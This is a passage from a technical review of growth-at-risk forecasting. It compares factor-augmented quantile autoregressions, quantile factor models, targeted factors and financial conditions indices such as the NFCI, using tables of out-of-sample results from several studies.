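| Production, expanding | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Employment, rolling | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Employment, expanding | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Gains of 19% to 32% remain, so averaging explains only a small part of the result. A more serious problem is that the models without factors always have five lags, while the three-factor model has two. The comparison is therefore between three factors and three extra lags, with six coefficients in each model. A QAR with two lags would have had three fewer coefficients to estimate. By the large-sample formula, three useless coefficients raise the loss at the 5% quantile by about 5% with 120 observations, so removing them from the QAR would raise a relative loss of 0.75 only to about 0.79. Overlapping forecasts add more estimation error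 than the formula allows for, but probably not enough to eliminate the three-factor model's gains.

The content of the lags may matter more than their number. Manzan's QAR uses growth over the past $h$ months, which is a full year for twelve-month forecasts. De Nicolò and Lucchetta appear to use the five latest monthly growth rates, which are noisy and cover less than half a year. If so, factors estimated from 164 series would give a smoother measure of the recent state of the economy, which better-chosen lags could partly have given too. This may be why their factors do so well at twelve months when Manzan's do not. Alternatively, a real difference in loss may not show up in his test statistics, or the difference in periods may matter, since forecasts that start in 1984 leave out the deep recessions of the early 1980s. The gains of 19% to 32% are best read as an upper limit on what factors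 add to a well-specified QAR.

Financial data may also have contributed. The panel contains 27 stock-market series and ten measures of financial risk, including the National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI), so the factors are not purely macroeconomic.

De Nicolò and Lucchetta report that, over the whole period, production growth fell below the averaged factor model's 5% quantile forecast 2% of the time at three months, 4% at six and 8% at twelve. From 2007 onwards the twelve-month figure was 12% for production and 13% for employment, more than twice the intended 5%. Autoregressions that add factors to the mean and let the variance change over time did much worse, with outcomes below their 5% forecasts 24% of the time for production and 36% for employment. The quantile regressions also had lower tick loss than these models, by 25% to 39% for production, so the form of the model mattered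 about as much as the factors did.

### One month ahead, against a longer QAR

Kynigakis and Panopoulou (2025), in *Modeling the distribution of key economic indicators in a data-rich environment*, repeat much of Manzan's exercise with newer data and more methods. They make 361 one-month-ahead forecasts of growth, covering December 1989 to December 2019. They use 126 candidate predictors and re-estimate each model on a rolling window of 240 months. The benchmark is an autoregression with one lag and stochastic volatility, in which shocks to growth and to volatility may be correlated.

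They add the factors in an unusual way, first fitting the QAR and then regressing its residuals on up to five principal components, with the lag coefficients left unchanged. This understates the effect of any factor that moves with past growth. If the same two steps were done with ordinary regression, a factor with a correlation of 0.9 with latest growth would receive only 19% of its true coefficient. The procedure therefore limits how much the factors can improve or worsen the forecasts.

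The table gives the test statistics at the 10% quantile. More negative values are again better. A random forest averages many decision trees, each fitted to a different random part of the data.

| Model | Production | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| QAR, one lag | 0.40 | −2.96 |
| QAR, up to twelve lags | −2.62 | −3.44 |
| Volatility benchmark with twelve lags | −2.59 | −2.72 |
| Longer QAR plus principal components | −2.97 | −3.81 |
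| Longer QAR plus LASSO on all series | 0.60 | −1.70 |
| Longer QAR plus random forest | −2.68 | −3.48 |
| Targeted factors, series chosen by LASSO | −2.52 | −2.45 |
| Targeted factors, series chosen by neural network | −2.94 | −3.47 |

Principal components improve only slightly on the longer QAR. For production, allowing twelve lags instead of one improves the statistic by about 3.0, and adding factors improves it by a further 0.3. Most of the factors' apparent gain over the benchmark is therefore due to the benchmark having a single lag. In Britain, too, a second lag of growth probably accounted for most of the gain that Phella's averages made over a QAR(1).

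The factors' small advantage varies by quantile. For both series, the factor model has a stronger statistic than the longer QAR at each quantile from 10% to 50%, but a weaker one at 60%, 70% and 80%. This fits Manzan's finding that macroeconomic information helps mainly in the lower part of the distribution, and is the opposite of Phella's result for Britain.

As in Manzan's study, the statistics do not measure the size of the gain at each quantile, but the mean forecasts offer a rough guide. Adding principal components lowers the mean squared error by 5.5% for production and 5.2% for employment, relative to the autoregression with up to twelve lags. If the errors shrank in the same proportion at every quantile, the tick loss would fall by a little under 3%. That is roughly a tenth of the gains in De Nicolò and Lucchetta's study, although the horizon is shorter here.

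The LASSO forecasts poorly, which contradicts Manzan. One likely cause is that Kynigakis and Panopoulou hold back the last tenth of each window, 24 months, and choose the penalty that forecasts those months best. At the 10% quantile, only two or three of the 24 outcomes should lie below the forecast, so the choice is close to random. Manzan set the penalty from theory, which required no such sample. Targeted factors built from the variables the LASSO selects also fail to match the longer QAR, and those built from a neural network's selections beat it only slightly. Since the study includes more than twenty ways of using the panel, some would look better than the QAR by chance.

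The results also depend on where the sample ends. When Kynigakis and Panopoulou extend it to March 2024, the models still beat the benchmark significantly for production, but mainly at the 10% and 20% quantiles. For employment, the pandemic worsens forecasts most for the models that use the large panel, and simple models with a single lag do best in the lower quantiles. This holds even though the univariate models include a dummy variable for March and April 2020.

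More recent work on monthly data does not yet include a forecasting test. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) fits one factor model to 116 US series and compares its in-sample tail estimates with those of separate quantile regressions. The factor model does as well or better for 80 of the series.

### From production to GDP

In their literature review, González-Rivera and colleagues group De Nicolò and Lucchetta's work on production and employment with research on growth-at-risk for GDP, and they use the same kind of regression for quarterly growth. The regression is easy to apply to GDP, but the forecasting gains may differ in size. Industry accounts for less than a fifth of US GDP, and its output is far more volatile than the rest. In De Nicolò and Lucchetta's data, monthly growth has a standard deviation of 0.73 percentage points for production and 0.28 for employment, and the correlation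 between the two is only 0.38.

The panels are also weighted towards industry. Thirteen of De Nicolò and Lucchetta's 164 series are the production index and its components. Their first three factors explain 71% of the variance of production growth in the same month but only 32% for employment. Even so, the factors improve employment forecasts nearly as much as production forecasts. This is the strongest monthly evidence that factors contain information about the wider economy.

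Even so, the gain for GDP would probably be smaller. Suppose half the variance of GDP forecast errors came from shocks shared with industry, and half from services and other sectors, which the factors did not help to predict. If the factors reduced the standard deviation of the shared part by 25%, they would reduce the standard deviation of the total error by only about 12%.

Estimation error also offsets more of the gain from factors in quarterly data. By the large-sample formula, each coefficient estimated at the 5% quantile raises the loss by about 1.2% with 180 monthly observations and by about 3.7% with the 60 quarterly observations that cover the same years. Three factors that would reduce the loss by 8% if their coefficients were known would therefore improve a monthly forecast by about 4% and worsen a quarterly one by about 3%. For forecasts several months ahead, overlap between monthly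 observations reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

Factors have an advantage in forecasting GDP because many monthly series are published before GDP is. In late June, a forecaster has official GDP growth figures only up to March but already has many monthly series for April and May. Factors can include those two months of data, which a QAR for quarterly GDP cannot use. The tests on monthly production miss this advantage, one of the main reasons to use factors, because their latest growth rate and latest factors refer to the same month.

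## Factors estimated for a chosen quantile

The forecasting tests so far have used only principal components as factors, except for the targeted factors in Manzan and in Kynigakis and Panopoulou. Principal components summarize the average movements of a panel without using the variable the forecaster wants to predict. Econometricians have proposed replacing them with either quantile factors, which describe a chosen quantile of the series in the panel, or targeted factors, which predict a chosen quantile of growth. Either kind could be called a "10% factor", but a factor that describes the 10% quantile of 200 series need not help forecast the 10% quantile of GDP growth.

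### Mean-shifting and quantile-specific factors

A mean-shifting factor moves the whole distribution of a series up or down. A quantile-specific factor moves some quantiles and leaves others alone, or moves them by different amounts. In *Quantile Factor Models*, Liang Chen, Juan Dolado and Jesús Gonzalo allow for both with one equation for the $\tau$ quantile of series $i$ at date $t$:

$$Q_\tau(X_{it}) = \lambda_i(\tau)'F_t(\tau).$$

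The loadings, the factors and the number of factors can all change with $\tau$. This flexibility is unnecessary if $X_{it}=\alpha_i f_t+\epsilon_{it}$, with errors unrelated to the factor, because every quantile then equals $\alpha_i f_t$ plus a constant and principal components recover the factor. Principal components also suffice if a single positive factor sets both the level and the spread, as in $X_{it}=\alpha_i f_t+\eta_i f_t\epsilon_{it}$, because the loadings then differ between quantiles but the factor does not. Principal components fail when a separate factor drives the spread, because they average it out.

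The factor itself can also change from one quantile to the next. Chen and colleagues give the example

$$X_{it}=\alpha_i f_{1t}+f_{2t}\,\epsilon_{it}+f_{3t}\,\epsilon_{it}^3,$$

where $\epsilon_{it}$ is standard normal and $f_{2t}$ and $f_{3t}$ are positive. Its $\tau$ quantile is $\alpha_i f_{1t}+z_\tau\,(f_{2t}+z_\tau^2 f_{3t})$, where $z_\tau$ is the normal quantile. At the 25% quantile the quantile-specific factor is $f_{2t}+0.45f_{3t}$, and at the 5% quantile it is $f_{2t}+2.71f_{3t}$. A period with a high $f_{3t}$ has much fatter tails and an almost unchanged middle.

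### Quantile factor analysis, step by step

To estimate such factors, Chen and colleagues replace the squared error in principal components with tick loss and minimise

$$\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_\tau\bigl(X_{it}-\lambda_i'F_t\bigr).$$

This has no exact solution, so they alternate between two sets of quantile regressions.

1. Standardise the series, fix the number of factors and give the factors random starting values.
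2. Holding the factors fixed, run a quantile regression over time for each series. The coefficients are its loadings.
3. Holding the loadings fixed, run a quantile regression across the series for each date. The coefficients are that date's factors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average tick loss stops falling.
5. Rescale the result so that the factors are uncorrelated and have an average square of one.

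Much the same alternating procedure would converge to the principal components if it used squared errors instead of tick loss. With tick loss, each regression is easy to solve, but the joint problem can have several local minima, and nobody has proved that the procedure finds the lowest one. In simulations, its estimates were always close to the true factors.

Chen and colleagues choose the number of factors by estimating eight and counting those whose average squared loading exceeds a threshold. In their simulations, the threshold is the largest factor's average squared loading divided by the cube root of $N$ or $T$, whichever is smaller. They apply the method to 211 quarterly US series from FRED-QD, covering 1960Q1 to 2019Q2. For this sample, the same threshold would be about 17% of the largest average squared loading. The table also gives the share of each quantile factor's variance that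 eight principal components explain.

| Quantile of the panel | Number of factors | Share explained by principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.80, 0.87 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| 75% | 5 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.32, 0.91 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.27 |

The threshold may be part of the reason that the number of factors falls towards the tails. The method has no intercept, and the 5% quantile of a standardised series is well below zero, so one factor has to act as the constant. Suppose the errors are normal and another factor shifts the mean of every series, explaining 20% of its variance. This mean-shifting factor affects the series equally at the 5% and 25% quantiles, with an average squared loading of 0.20 at both. The near-constant factor's average squared loading is 2.16 at the 5% quantile and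 0.36 at the 25% quantile. The mean-shifting factor is therefore counted at the 25% quantile but not at the 5% quantile, where its average squared loading is only 9% of the near-constant factor's.

The factors that principal components miss are in the upper tail of the panel. High values in the panel do not always mean a strong economy, since unemployment and credit spreads rise in recessions. Reversing the sign of a series swaps its 90% and 10% quantiles. This does not affect principal components, but it can change quantile factors. The estimates may therefore depend on whether a statistical agency publishes the share of people in work or the share out of work. This choice would not matter if the same factors governed both tails, but the US figures of 0.73 at the 5% quantile and 0.26 at the 95% quantile suggest that they do not.

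Quantile-specific factors also need a lot of data. Chen and colleagues simulated panels with two factors that shift the mean and one that changes only the spread. At the 25% quantile, the estimated factors captured 34% of the variance of the spread factor with 50 series and 50 dates, 69% with 100 of each and 94% with 200 of each.

### Correlated errors

The proof that quantile factor analysis recovers the true factors assumes that, given the factors, the errors are independent across series and dates, which macroeconomic errors are not. Xiaochun Liu's *Approximate Quantile Factor Models* examines how much dependence the method can tolerate. For principal components, the usual condition is that no common movement in the errors grows with the size of the panel, which one can check from the covariance matrix. That condition does not work for quantiles, because a common shock might move the 5%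 quantile of every error while leaving all means and covariances unchanged. The shock would not show up in the covariance matrix, but it would be an omitted quantile factor, and the estimates could be wrong however large the panel.

Liu instead limits how far sums of bounded functions of the errors can stray from their expected values:

$$P\Bigl(\Bigl|\sum_{i,t}\bigl[g_{it}(\epsilon_{it})-\mathrm{E}\,g_{it}(\epsilon_{it})\bigr]\Bigr|\ge x\Bigr)\le 2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{x^2}{C\sum_{i,t}c_{it}^2}\Bigr).$$

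Here $c_{it}$ is the range of the function $g_{it}$, and $C$ measures dependence. Bounded functions are relevant because quantile regression depends mainly on whether each error lies above or below a line. Independent errors have $C=1/2$, and if each error depends on at most $m$ others, $C$ is at most $(m+1)/2$. Under this condition the method still works without modification, but the bound on its estimation error grows in proportion to $\sqrt C$. With $m=9$, the bound is up to 3.2 times as large as under independence.

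In the FRED panels, Liu finds serial correlation in 40% to 90% of the series, measured on indicators of whether each observation is above or below the quantile. Allowing for dependence raises the factors' standard errors in the tails by 40% to 60%. In simulations with strongly persistent errors, 95% confidence intervals contained the true loading only 59% of the time. Liu draws no conclusion about forecasts.

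### A probabilistic version

Tail factors are also hard to estimate in small samples, because few observations lie near an extreme quantile. Korobilis and Schröder (2024), in *Probabilistic Quantile Factor Analysis*, therefore shrink the loadings. They assume that the errors follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution with density

$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{\sigma}\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\rho_\tau(u)}{\sigma}\Bigr).$$

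An error with a higher tick loss has a lower density, so for a given scale $\sigma$ the most likely factors and loadings are those that minimise tick loss. The distribution turns the minimisation into a statistical model to which Korobilis and Schröder can add prior beliefs, and it need not describe the errors realistically. They give each loading a normal prior with mean zero and its own precision $\alpha$ (the inverse of the variance), which they estimate from the data. If the data alone would give a loading of 0.5 with a precision of 20, and $\alpha$ is 5, the estimate shrinks to $0.5\times 20/25=0.4$. Loadings that the data barely determine shrink almost to zero.

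Korobilis and Schröder approximate the posterior distribution with variational Bayes, because computing it exactly would require long simulations. Their method treats the factors, the loadings and the scales of the errors as independent blocks. The algorithm updates each block given the current averages of the others, and stops when a lower bound on the likelihood of the data no longer rises. The bound also helps to choose the number of factors, and in simulations this method gave the right number in 88% to 98% of cases.

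In simulations with heavy-tailed errors or outliers, the probabilistic version recovered the factors better than the original at the 25% and 75% quantiles and performed equally well at the median. The original did better when the errors formed two well-separated clusters. Shrinkage should matter most at the 5% quantile, which is much further into the tail than the quantiles in these comparisons.

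### What quantile factors have forecast

Chen and colleagues ran two forecasting exercises with the FRED-QD panel and reported numerical results only for the one on mean growth. For each quarter from 1990Q1 to 2019Q2, they forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead with an autoregression estimated on a rolling window of 120 quarters, and then added factors. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the autoregression.

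| Factors added to the autoregression | Whole period | To 2007Q2 | From 2007Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.964 | 0.946 | 0.985 |
| Principal components and 90% factor | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.977 |
| Principal components and 99% factor | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| Principal components and both | 0.956 | 0.926 | 1.000 |

The 90% factor lowers the mean squared error by a further 2%. If the errors shrank in the same proportion at every quantile, tick loss would fall by about 1%. Even this small gain benefits from hindsight, because Chen and colleagues chose the 90% and 99% factors after seeing that principal components explained them poorly in the full sample, which a forecaster in 1990 would not have had. The exercise also does not test quantile forecasts, because the quantile factors enter an ordinary regression for the mean.

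Their other exercise does concern the distribution of growth, and it uses the right benchmark, a model with four lags of growth alone. They forecast the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles one quarter and one year ahead with this model and with one that adds quantile factors. They then fit a skewed $t$ distribution to the four quantiles and score it by its density at the actual outcome, so a higher score is better. The model with factors often scored higher, "sometimes by a large margin", but they only plot the scores over time and report no average, significance test or loss by quantile. A model can score higher in most quarters and still have a lower average score than its rival, for example if it gains 0.01 in 80 quarters and loses 0.05 in 20. The comparison also leaves out principal components, so it cannot show whether quantile factors improve on them.

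Korobilis and Schröder use their factors to forecast weekly economic activity from the 105 series behind the National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI); monthly production, inflation and interest rates from nine indices of policy uncertainty; and quarterly GDP growth from about 1,000 daily financial series. The factor for the 90% quantile of the panel did best for weekly activity, monthly production and GDP growth. One explanation is that many financial series, such as credit spreads, are high when markets are under stress, so their 90% quantile reflects conditions where they are worst. For GDP, Korobilis and Schröder emphasize the gain over mean and median factors from the same data. That comparison does not show whether factors improve on forecasts based on past growth.

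### Targeting a quantile of growth

Targeted-factor methods use GDP growth when estimating the factors. Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt introduced one such method, partial quantile regression, in 2016. It estimates factors for a given quantile level.

1. For each series separately, run a quantile regression of next period's growth on that series and keep the slope.
2. For each date, regress the values of all the series on their slopes. The coefficient is the factor for that date. It is high when the series with positive slopes are high and those with negative slopes are low.
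3. Run a quantile regression of next period's growth on this factor.

The procedure yields only one factor per quantile. Chavez-Lopez and Lee (2025), in *Quantile-Covariance Three-Pass Regression Filter*, explain that the equivalent method for the mean can extract several factors because it regresses each series on several target variables at once. This reverses the usual direction of regression, which is harmless for the mean because covariance is symmetric. Quantile regression has no such symmetry, so regressing a credit spread on growth would estimate a quantile of the spread, not of growth.

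Chavez-Lopez and Lee avoid this problem by replacing growth with an indicator that equals one when growth is above its $\tau$ quantile and zero otherwise. The quantile covariance between growth and a series is the ordinary covariance between this indicator and the series, which is symmetric.

1. Construct the indicator from the unconditional quantile of growth.
2. Regress each series on the indicator by least squares. At the 10% quantile, the slope is the average of the series before normal quarters minus its average before the worst tenth of quarters.
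3. For each date, regress the series on their slopes to obtain the factor.
4. Run a quantile regression of growth on the factor.
5. To add a factor, construct another indicator for whether growth was above the quantile fitted in step 4. Regress each series on all the indicators together and repeat the later steps.

The method is weakest in step 2 because, with 100 quarters and a 5% quantile, five quarters determine how every series enters the factor. Chavez-Lopez and Lee note that in simulations with fewer than 100 observations their filter forecasts less well than partial quantile regression. In larger samples, recovering several factors improves forecasts. They simulated 100 series over 200 dates, with three of six factors determining the target. At the 10% quantile with independent noise, the filter with three factors reduced tick loss by 50.9% relative to a constant forecast, compared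 with 44.5% for partial quantile regression and 51.5% for six principal components. With strongly correlated noise, the figures were 46.4%, 38.1% and 33.5%. Targeting therefore helped when noise made it hard for principal components to find the relevant factors, and was slightly harmful otherwise.

### Tests of the filter

Chavez-Lopez and Lee forecast growth in US industrial production from the series that make up the NFCI, using data from June 2007 to December 2023. The forecasts start in August 2011 and use an expanding window. The table gives the percentage by which each model's tick loss is below that of the unconditional quantile.

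| Model | 3 months (5% / 10% / 50%) | 12 months (5% / 10% / 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| NFCI | 15.8 / 12.2 / −4.9 | 24.8 / 20.4 / −2.6 |
| Three principal components | 20.8 / 14.0 / −10.6 | 38.4 / 32.8 / 7.5 |
| Partial quantile regression | 19.9 / 14.9 / 0.2 | 35.5 / 29.8 / 5.3 |
| Filter, one factor | 19.1 / 14.9 / 2.9 | 30.7 / 24.9 / 7.7 |
| Filter, three factors | 27.2 / 26.8 / 8.8 | 37.5 / 46.1 / 21.6 |

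Comparing the filter with principal components, using three factors for both, best isolates what targeting the quantile adds. At the 10% quantile, the filter's loss relative to principal components is 0.85 at three months and 0.80 at twelve. At the 5% quantile, it is 0.92 at three months and 1.01 at twelve, so the gain disappears at twelve months. With one factor, the filter is no better than partial quantile regression in the lower tail.

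None of these models contains past production growth, so some of the gain over the unconditional quantile may come from information that a quantile autoregression (QAR) would also use. The sample is also short, with 149 outcomes, of which about seven would fall below correct 5% quantile forecasts. Many of the worst outcomes must come from the 2020 slump. Chavez-Lopez and Lee report no significance tests.

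They also forecast GDP growth one quarter ahead from 16 measures of financial risk, using data from 1971 to 2011. The table again gives the percentage reduction in tick loss, at the 5%, 10% and 25% quantiles.

| Model | 40-quarter window, forecasts from 1981 | 120-quarter window, forecasts from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 measures separately | −111.7 / −29.5 / 15.0 | 48.9 / 66.9 / 66.2 |
| One principal component | 14.9 / 18.9 / 5.5 | 12.1 / 29.2 / 38.9 |
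| Partial quantile regression | 18.6 / 28.1 / 15.7 | 58.9 / 53.6 / 58.8 |
| Filter, one factor | 21.3 / 27.8 / 24.8 | 58.5 / 65.6 / 56.5 |
| Filter, one factor, monthly series | 55.0 / 60.8 / 51.8 | 61.0 / 59.5 / 61.0 |

With 40 quarters, the regression on all 16 measures (top row) more than doubles the loss at the 5% quantile because it has many coefficients to estimate. With 120 quarters, it has the lowest loss in the table at the 10% and 25% quantiles, so compressing the measures into a factor does not help there.

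Past growth may account for most of the 50% or 60% reductions in tick loss, but the table has no row for growth alone. Chavez-Lopez and Lee describe the target as annual growth and include current growth as a predictor. If annual growth means growth over four quarters, overlap alone gives neighbouring values a correlation of 0.75. With normal errors, the latest growth value alone would then reduce tick loss by $1-\sqrt{1-0.75^2}$, or 34%. With the correlation of 0.90 that Phella found for Britain, the reduction would be 56%.

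The monthly and quarterly versions should give almost the same forecasts, although the bottom row seems to favour monthly data. The monthly version computes a factor for each month and adds up the three months in a quarter. Because the factor is a weighted sum of the series with the same weights every month, this total equals the factor computed from the quarterly sums of the series. The quarterly version uses quarterly averages, which are a third of those sums.

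Something else must have raised the reduction at the 5% quantile from 21% to 55%, possibly the treatment of current growth. Current growth is a quarterly series, so it has to enter the monthly version's regression as a separate term, but in the quarterly version it may be one of the series that the methods compress. That would also explain why one principal component, which ignores the target, does so badly, while a targeted factor can give current growth a large weight.

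### A targeted financial conditions index

The most direct evidence on GDP comes from Eguren-Martin, Kösem and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Financial Conditions Indices and Growth-at-Risk*. They extract principal components from the more than 100 series behind the NFCI, keep the first $r$, and rotate them. With two components, the rotated index is

$$I_t(\theta)=\cos\theta\,F_{1t}+\sin\theta\,F_{2t}.$$

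A search over the angle $\theta$ minimizes the in-sample tick loss in a quantile regression of future growth on a constant, past growth and the index. With $r$ components there are $r-1$ angles. The search is repeated for each quantile and horizon, and $r$ is limited to 15% of the number of series.

This method is equivalent to the ordinary factor-augmented quantile autoregression (FA-QAR). For example, if the index has a coefficient of 5, with $\cos\theta=0.6$ and $\sin\theta=0.8$, the fitted quantile contains $3F_{1t}+4F_{2t}$. Any pair of coefficients on the two components corresponds to some angle and some coefficient on the index, and the same holds for any $r$, so a quantile regression on the first $r$ components gives the same fitted quantile without a search. Eguren-Martin and colleagues place their method in Ando and Tsay's framework. The rotation gives policymakers a single series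 to plot and interpret, but it does not forecast better than an FA-QAR with the same components.

Their rule for choosing $r$ tends to include components that do not help in the tails. They pick the value with the best fit after an adjustment that, with 100 quarters, requires each extra coefficient to lower the loss by about 1%. By the large-sample formula, even a useless coefficient lowers the in-sample loss at the 5% quantile by 2.2% on average.

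The test covers forecasts of US growth for 1999Q1 to 2019Q4, one quarter and one year ahead. Eguren-Martin and colleagues re-estimate the targeted index for every forecast from the financial series available at the time, but use revised GDP figures. They compare it with the NFCI, the first principal component and an index from partial quantile regression. All four models add an index to past growth, so the test cannot show whether a targeted index improves on a QAR, which uses past growth alone. The table gives the average loss of each alternative divided by that of the targeted index, so a ratio above 1 means the targeted index had the lower loss.

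| Part of the distribution | One quarter ahead (first component / NFCI / partial quantile regression) | One year ahead (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1.03 / 1.03 / 1.17 | 1.12 / 1.13 / 1.31 |
| Centre | 1.03 / 1.03 / 1.18 | 1.09 / 1.13 / 1.31 |
| Left tail | 1.02 / 1.04 / 1.19 | 1.15 / 1.18 / 1.41 |
| Right tail | 1.04 / 1.04 / 1.13 | 1.10 / 1.09 / 1.22 |

One year ahead, the targeted index's left-tail loss is 0.87 times that of the first component, 0.85 times that of the NFCI and 0.71 times that of partial quantile regression. One quarter ahead, its loss is only 2% to 4% lower than those of the first component and the NFCI. Eguren-Martin and colleagues report that nearly all the differences are significant at the 10% level. However, the year-ahead forecasts overlap, and the 84 quarters contain only 21 separate years and one deep recession.

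The left-tail score is also less concentrated on growth-at-risk than one might expect from its name. It is an average of tick losses over all quantiles with weights of $(1-\tau)^2$, so the median still has a weight of 0.25. If growth were normal and the forecasts correct, quantiles below 10% would contribute only about a tenth of the score. A plot of tick loss by quantile partly makes up for this, and it shows that the targeted index does at least as well as every rival at each quantile, at both horizons.

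### Where the gains come from

All four models draw on the same panel, so the choice of financial series cannot explain these gains. That choice could explain an advantage over factors from a general macroeconomic panel, but Eguren-Martin and colleagues do not test such factors.

Partial quantile regression targets both growth and the chosen quantile, but it does worst in every row. This is probably because it estimates a separate slope for each of about 100 series, and these slopes pick up chance correlations with growth. If the series were pure noise, unrelated to growth and to each other, a least-squares version of the factor built from 100 series over 100 quarters would still have an in-sample correlation of about 0.71 with growth, and none out of sample. With 16 series, the in-sample correlation would be 0.37. Real series move together, which limits the problem, but chance correlations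 may still explain why the method does respectably in Chavez-Lopez and Lee's panel of 16 risk measures and poorly in the larger one. Eguren-Martin and colleagues also suspect that their method does better because it discards series-specific noise before fitting growth.

The gain over the first principal component probably comes from using more components, with weights that depend on growth. This agrees with Stock and Watson's production forecasts, where the second factor accounted for most of the improvement, and with the three-factor results for the filter. These results favor including several financial factors in an FA-QAR. An index that ranks components by how much of the panel they explain will do worse if the useful ones are not the largest.

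There is much less evidence that each quantile needs its own factor. The year-ahead gain over the first component is larger in the left tail than in the centre, where it is still 8%. The index for the 5% quantile puts more weight on credit and risk indicators, and the index for the median puts more on leverage. But different weights on strongly correlated series can produce similar forecasts. The test would be to forecast the 5% quantile with the median's index, re-estimating only the index's coefficient, but Eguren-Martin and colleagues do not report this.

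## Financial conditions indices, first-published data and other countries

Eguren-Martin and colleagues build their targeted indices by reweighting the series behind the National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI). The NFCI is the best-known factor in growth forecasting, and most research on growth-at-risk starts from it. The Chicago Fed updates it every week from 46 weekly, 33 monthly and 26 quarterly series, including credit spreads, stock-market volatility, surveys of bank lending and ratios of debt to GDP. It uses a dynamic factor model, which also specifies how the factor depends on its own past, so it can combine series of different frequencies and handle missing values. Ordinary principal components need a value for every series at every date. A positive NFCI means that financial conditions are tighter than average.

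### How the index moves the distribution

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone estimate a factor-augmented quantile autoregression (FA-QAR) with one lag of growth and a financial conditions index as its only factor. They forecast annualized US GDP growth over the next one or four quarters, using data from 1973 to 2015. The index has a large negative coefficient only at low quantiles, and that coefficient hardly changes when current growth is added to the regression. The coefficient on current growth is about the same at every quantile.

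If the slopes on past growth are equal across quantiles, a QAR shifts the whole US distribution up or down and does not widen the lower tail after weak growth. It is therefore an easier benchmark to beat in the United States than in Germany, where Lissona and Ruiz found slopes that fall sharply from the low quantiles to the high ones.

The high quantiles hardly move because a rise in the index lowers mean growth and raises its standard deviation, and these effects nearly cancel in the upper tail. If a one-unit rise lowers the mean by 1 percentage point and raises the standard deviation by 0.6 points, then with normal errors the 5% quantile falls by $1+1.645\times0.6$, or about 2 points, while the 95% quantile hardly changes. Adrian and colleagues confirm that a model with normal errors reproduces the pattern if both the mean and the log of the variance depend on the index and on growth, so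 the asymmetry does not require skewed shocks.

They also try individual financial variables in place of the index. The fitted quantiles respond most to the full index, followed by stock-market volatility, the term spread and the credit spread. In sample, at least, a single factor built from 105 series does better than a familiar individual series. Cho and Rho reproduced the original estimates in 2023, and a public atlas of replications lists the result as robust.

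### The test against growth alone

Adrian and colleagues test the model out of sample by first estimating it on data from 1973 to 1992, then forecasting one and four quarters ahead with an expanding window until the end of 2015. The out-of-sample quantiles are almost identical to the in-sample ones, even though the growth data used to estimate the coefficients for the 2008 crisis did not yet include it.

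Adrian and colleagues compare the model that includes the financial conditions index with one that uses only growth, and score each forecast by the probability density it gave to the actual outcome. The model with the index often scores higher and rarely scores lower. However, they only plot the scores over time, and don't report an average score, a significance test or the tick loss at the low quantiles.

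The score can also be higher for an overconfident forecast. Suppose growth has a standard normal distribution. A forecaster who states that distribution correctly gets an average density of 0.28, and one who halves the standard deviation gets 0.36. Because most quarters are calm, a model can score well by being overconfident in them. In upswings, the model with the index gives a narrower distribution than the model with growth alone, so its frequent wins may come more from calm quarters than from warnings of bad ones.

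Adrian and colleagues also check what share of outcomes fell below each forecast quantile. Both models pass this test at the low quantiles and fail it near the centre, so it gives no reason to prefer the index. The test is also weak because there are only about 90 forecasts.

Liberty Street Economics draws the stronger conclusion from this exercise that the procedure would have given well-calibrated and sharp forecasts in real time over two decades. However, the exercise used revised GDP data and a version of the index that was not available in 1993 or 2007.

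### What finance adds to real activity

The NFCI rises in recessions, when employment, orders and output fall. Some of the information it adds to a forecast may therefore be about the real economy and available from other series. *When Is Growth at Risk?* (Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues, 2020) separates this information from what is specific to the financial series. It extracts a global factor from 112 monthly US series, including the financial ones, and then a second factor that enters only the financial series and is uncorrelated with the global factor.

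The out-of-sample exercise compares three sets of predictors, which are current growth alone, growth and the global factor, and growth with both the global and financial factors. The first estimation window covers only 36 quarters, from 1975 to early 1984, and the window then expands until 2019. One quarter ahead, the models with and without the financial factor have nearly identical scores. Four quarters ahead, adding the financial factor improves the scores very slightly, and only in part of the sample.

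The result is negative for the financial factor, but the global factor does better. At the four-quarter horizon, only the forecasts that use the global factor show substantial contractions around recessions, and they do so after a long delay. The growth-only model performs particularly badly during the 2008–09 recession, and none of the three models predicted its onset. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues focus on comparing their two factor models, so they do not report the global factor's average loss relative to the growth-only model.

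The index can look valuable to Adrian and colleagues, who compare it with growth alone, and nearly useless here, where the comparison is with the global factor. Suppose the NFCI has a correlation of 0.8 with the global factor, and a one-standard-deviation rise in the index lowers the 5% quantile of growth by half a standard deviation of the forecast error. With normal errors, a model with only growth has a loss about 12.5% higher than one that also includes the index. The global factor can recover 8 percentage points of that, which leaves 4.5 for the purely financial part. With 100 quarters, estimating the extra coefficient raises the loss by 2.2%, so the net gain is about 10% for the index over growth alone and about 2% for the financial factor over the global factor.

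### Can anyone estimate the changing shape?

Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also examine how precisely changes in the distribution can be estimated. They let its centre, scale and asymmetry depend on growth and the two factors, and compute 90% bands with Bayesian methods. The mean varies over time and has fairly narrow bands. The bands for the standard deviation are wide, and those for skewness are wider still. The estimated risk of a recession also varies, but nearly all of this variation comes from the mean.

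If only the mean moved, quantile forecasts would add nothing to a forecast of the mean, but the evidence does not establish that only the mean moved. Giovanni Ricco, one of the study's authors, said of the volatility result that one could draw a flat line through the uncertainty band. Constant volatility is therefore possible, but the result does not make it likely. Nellie Liang, who discussed the paper, pointed out that the uncertain quarters are the recessions, which matter most for growth-at-risk.

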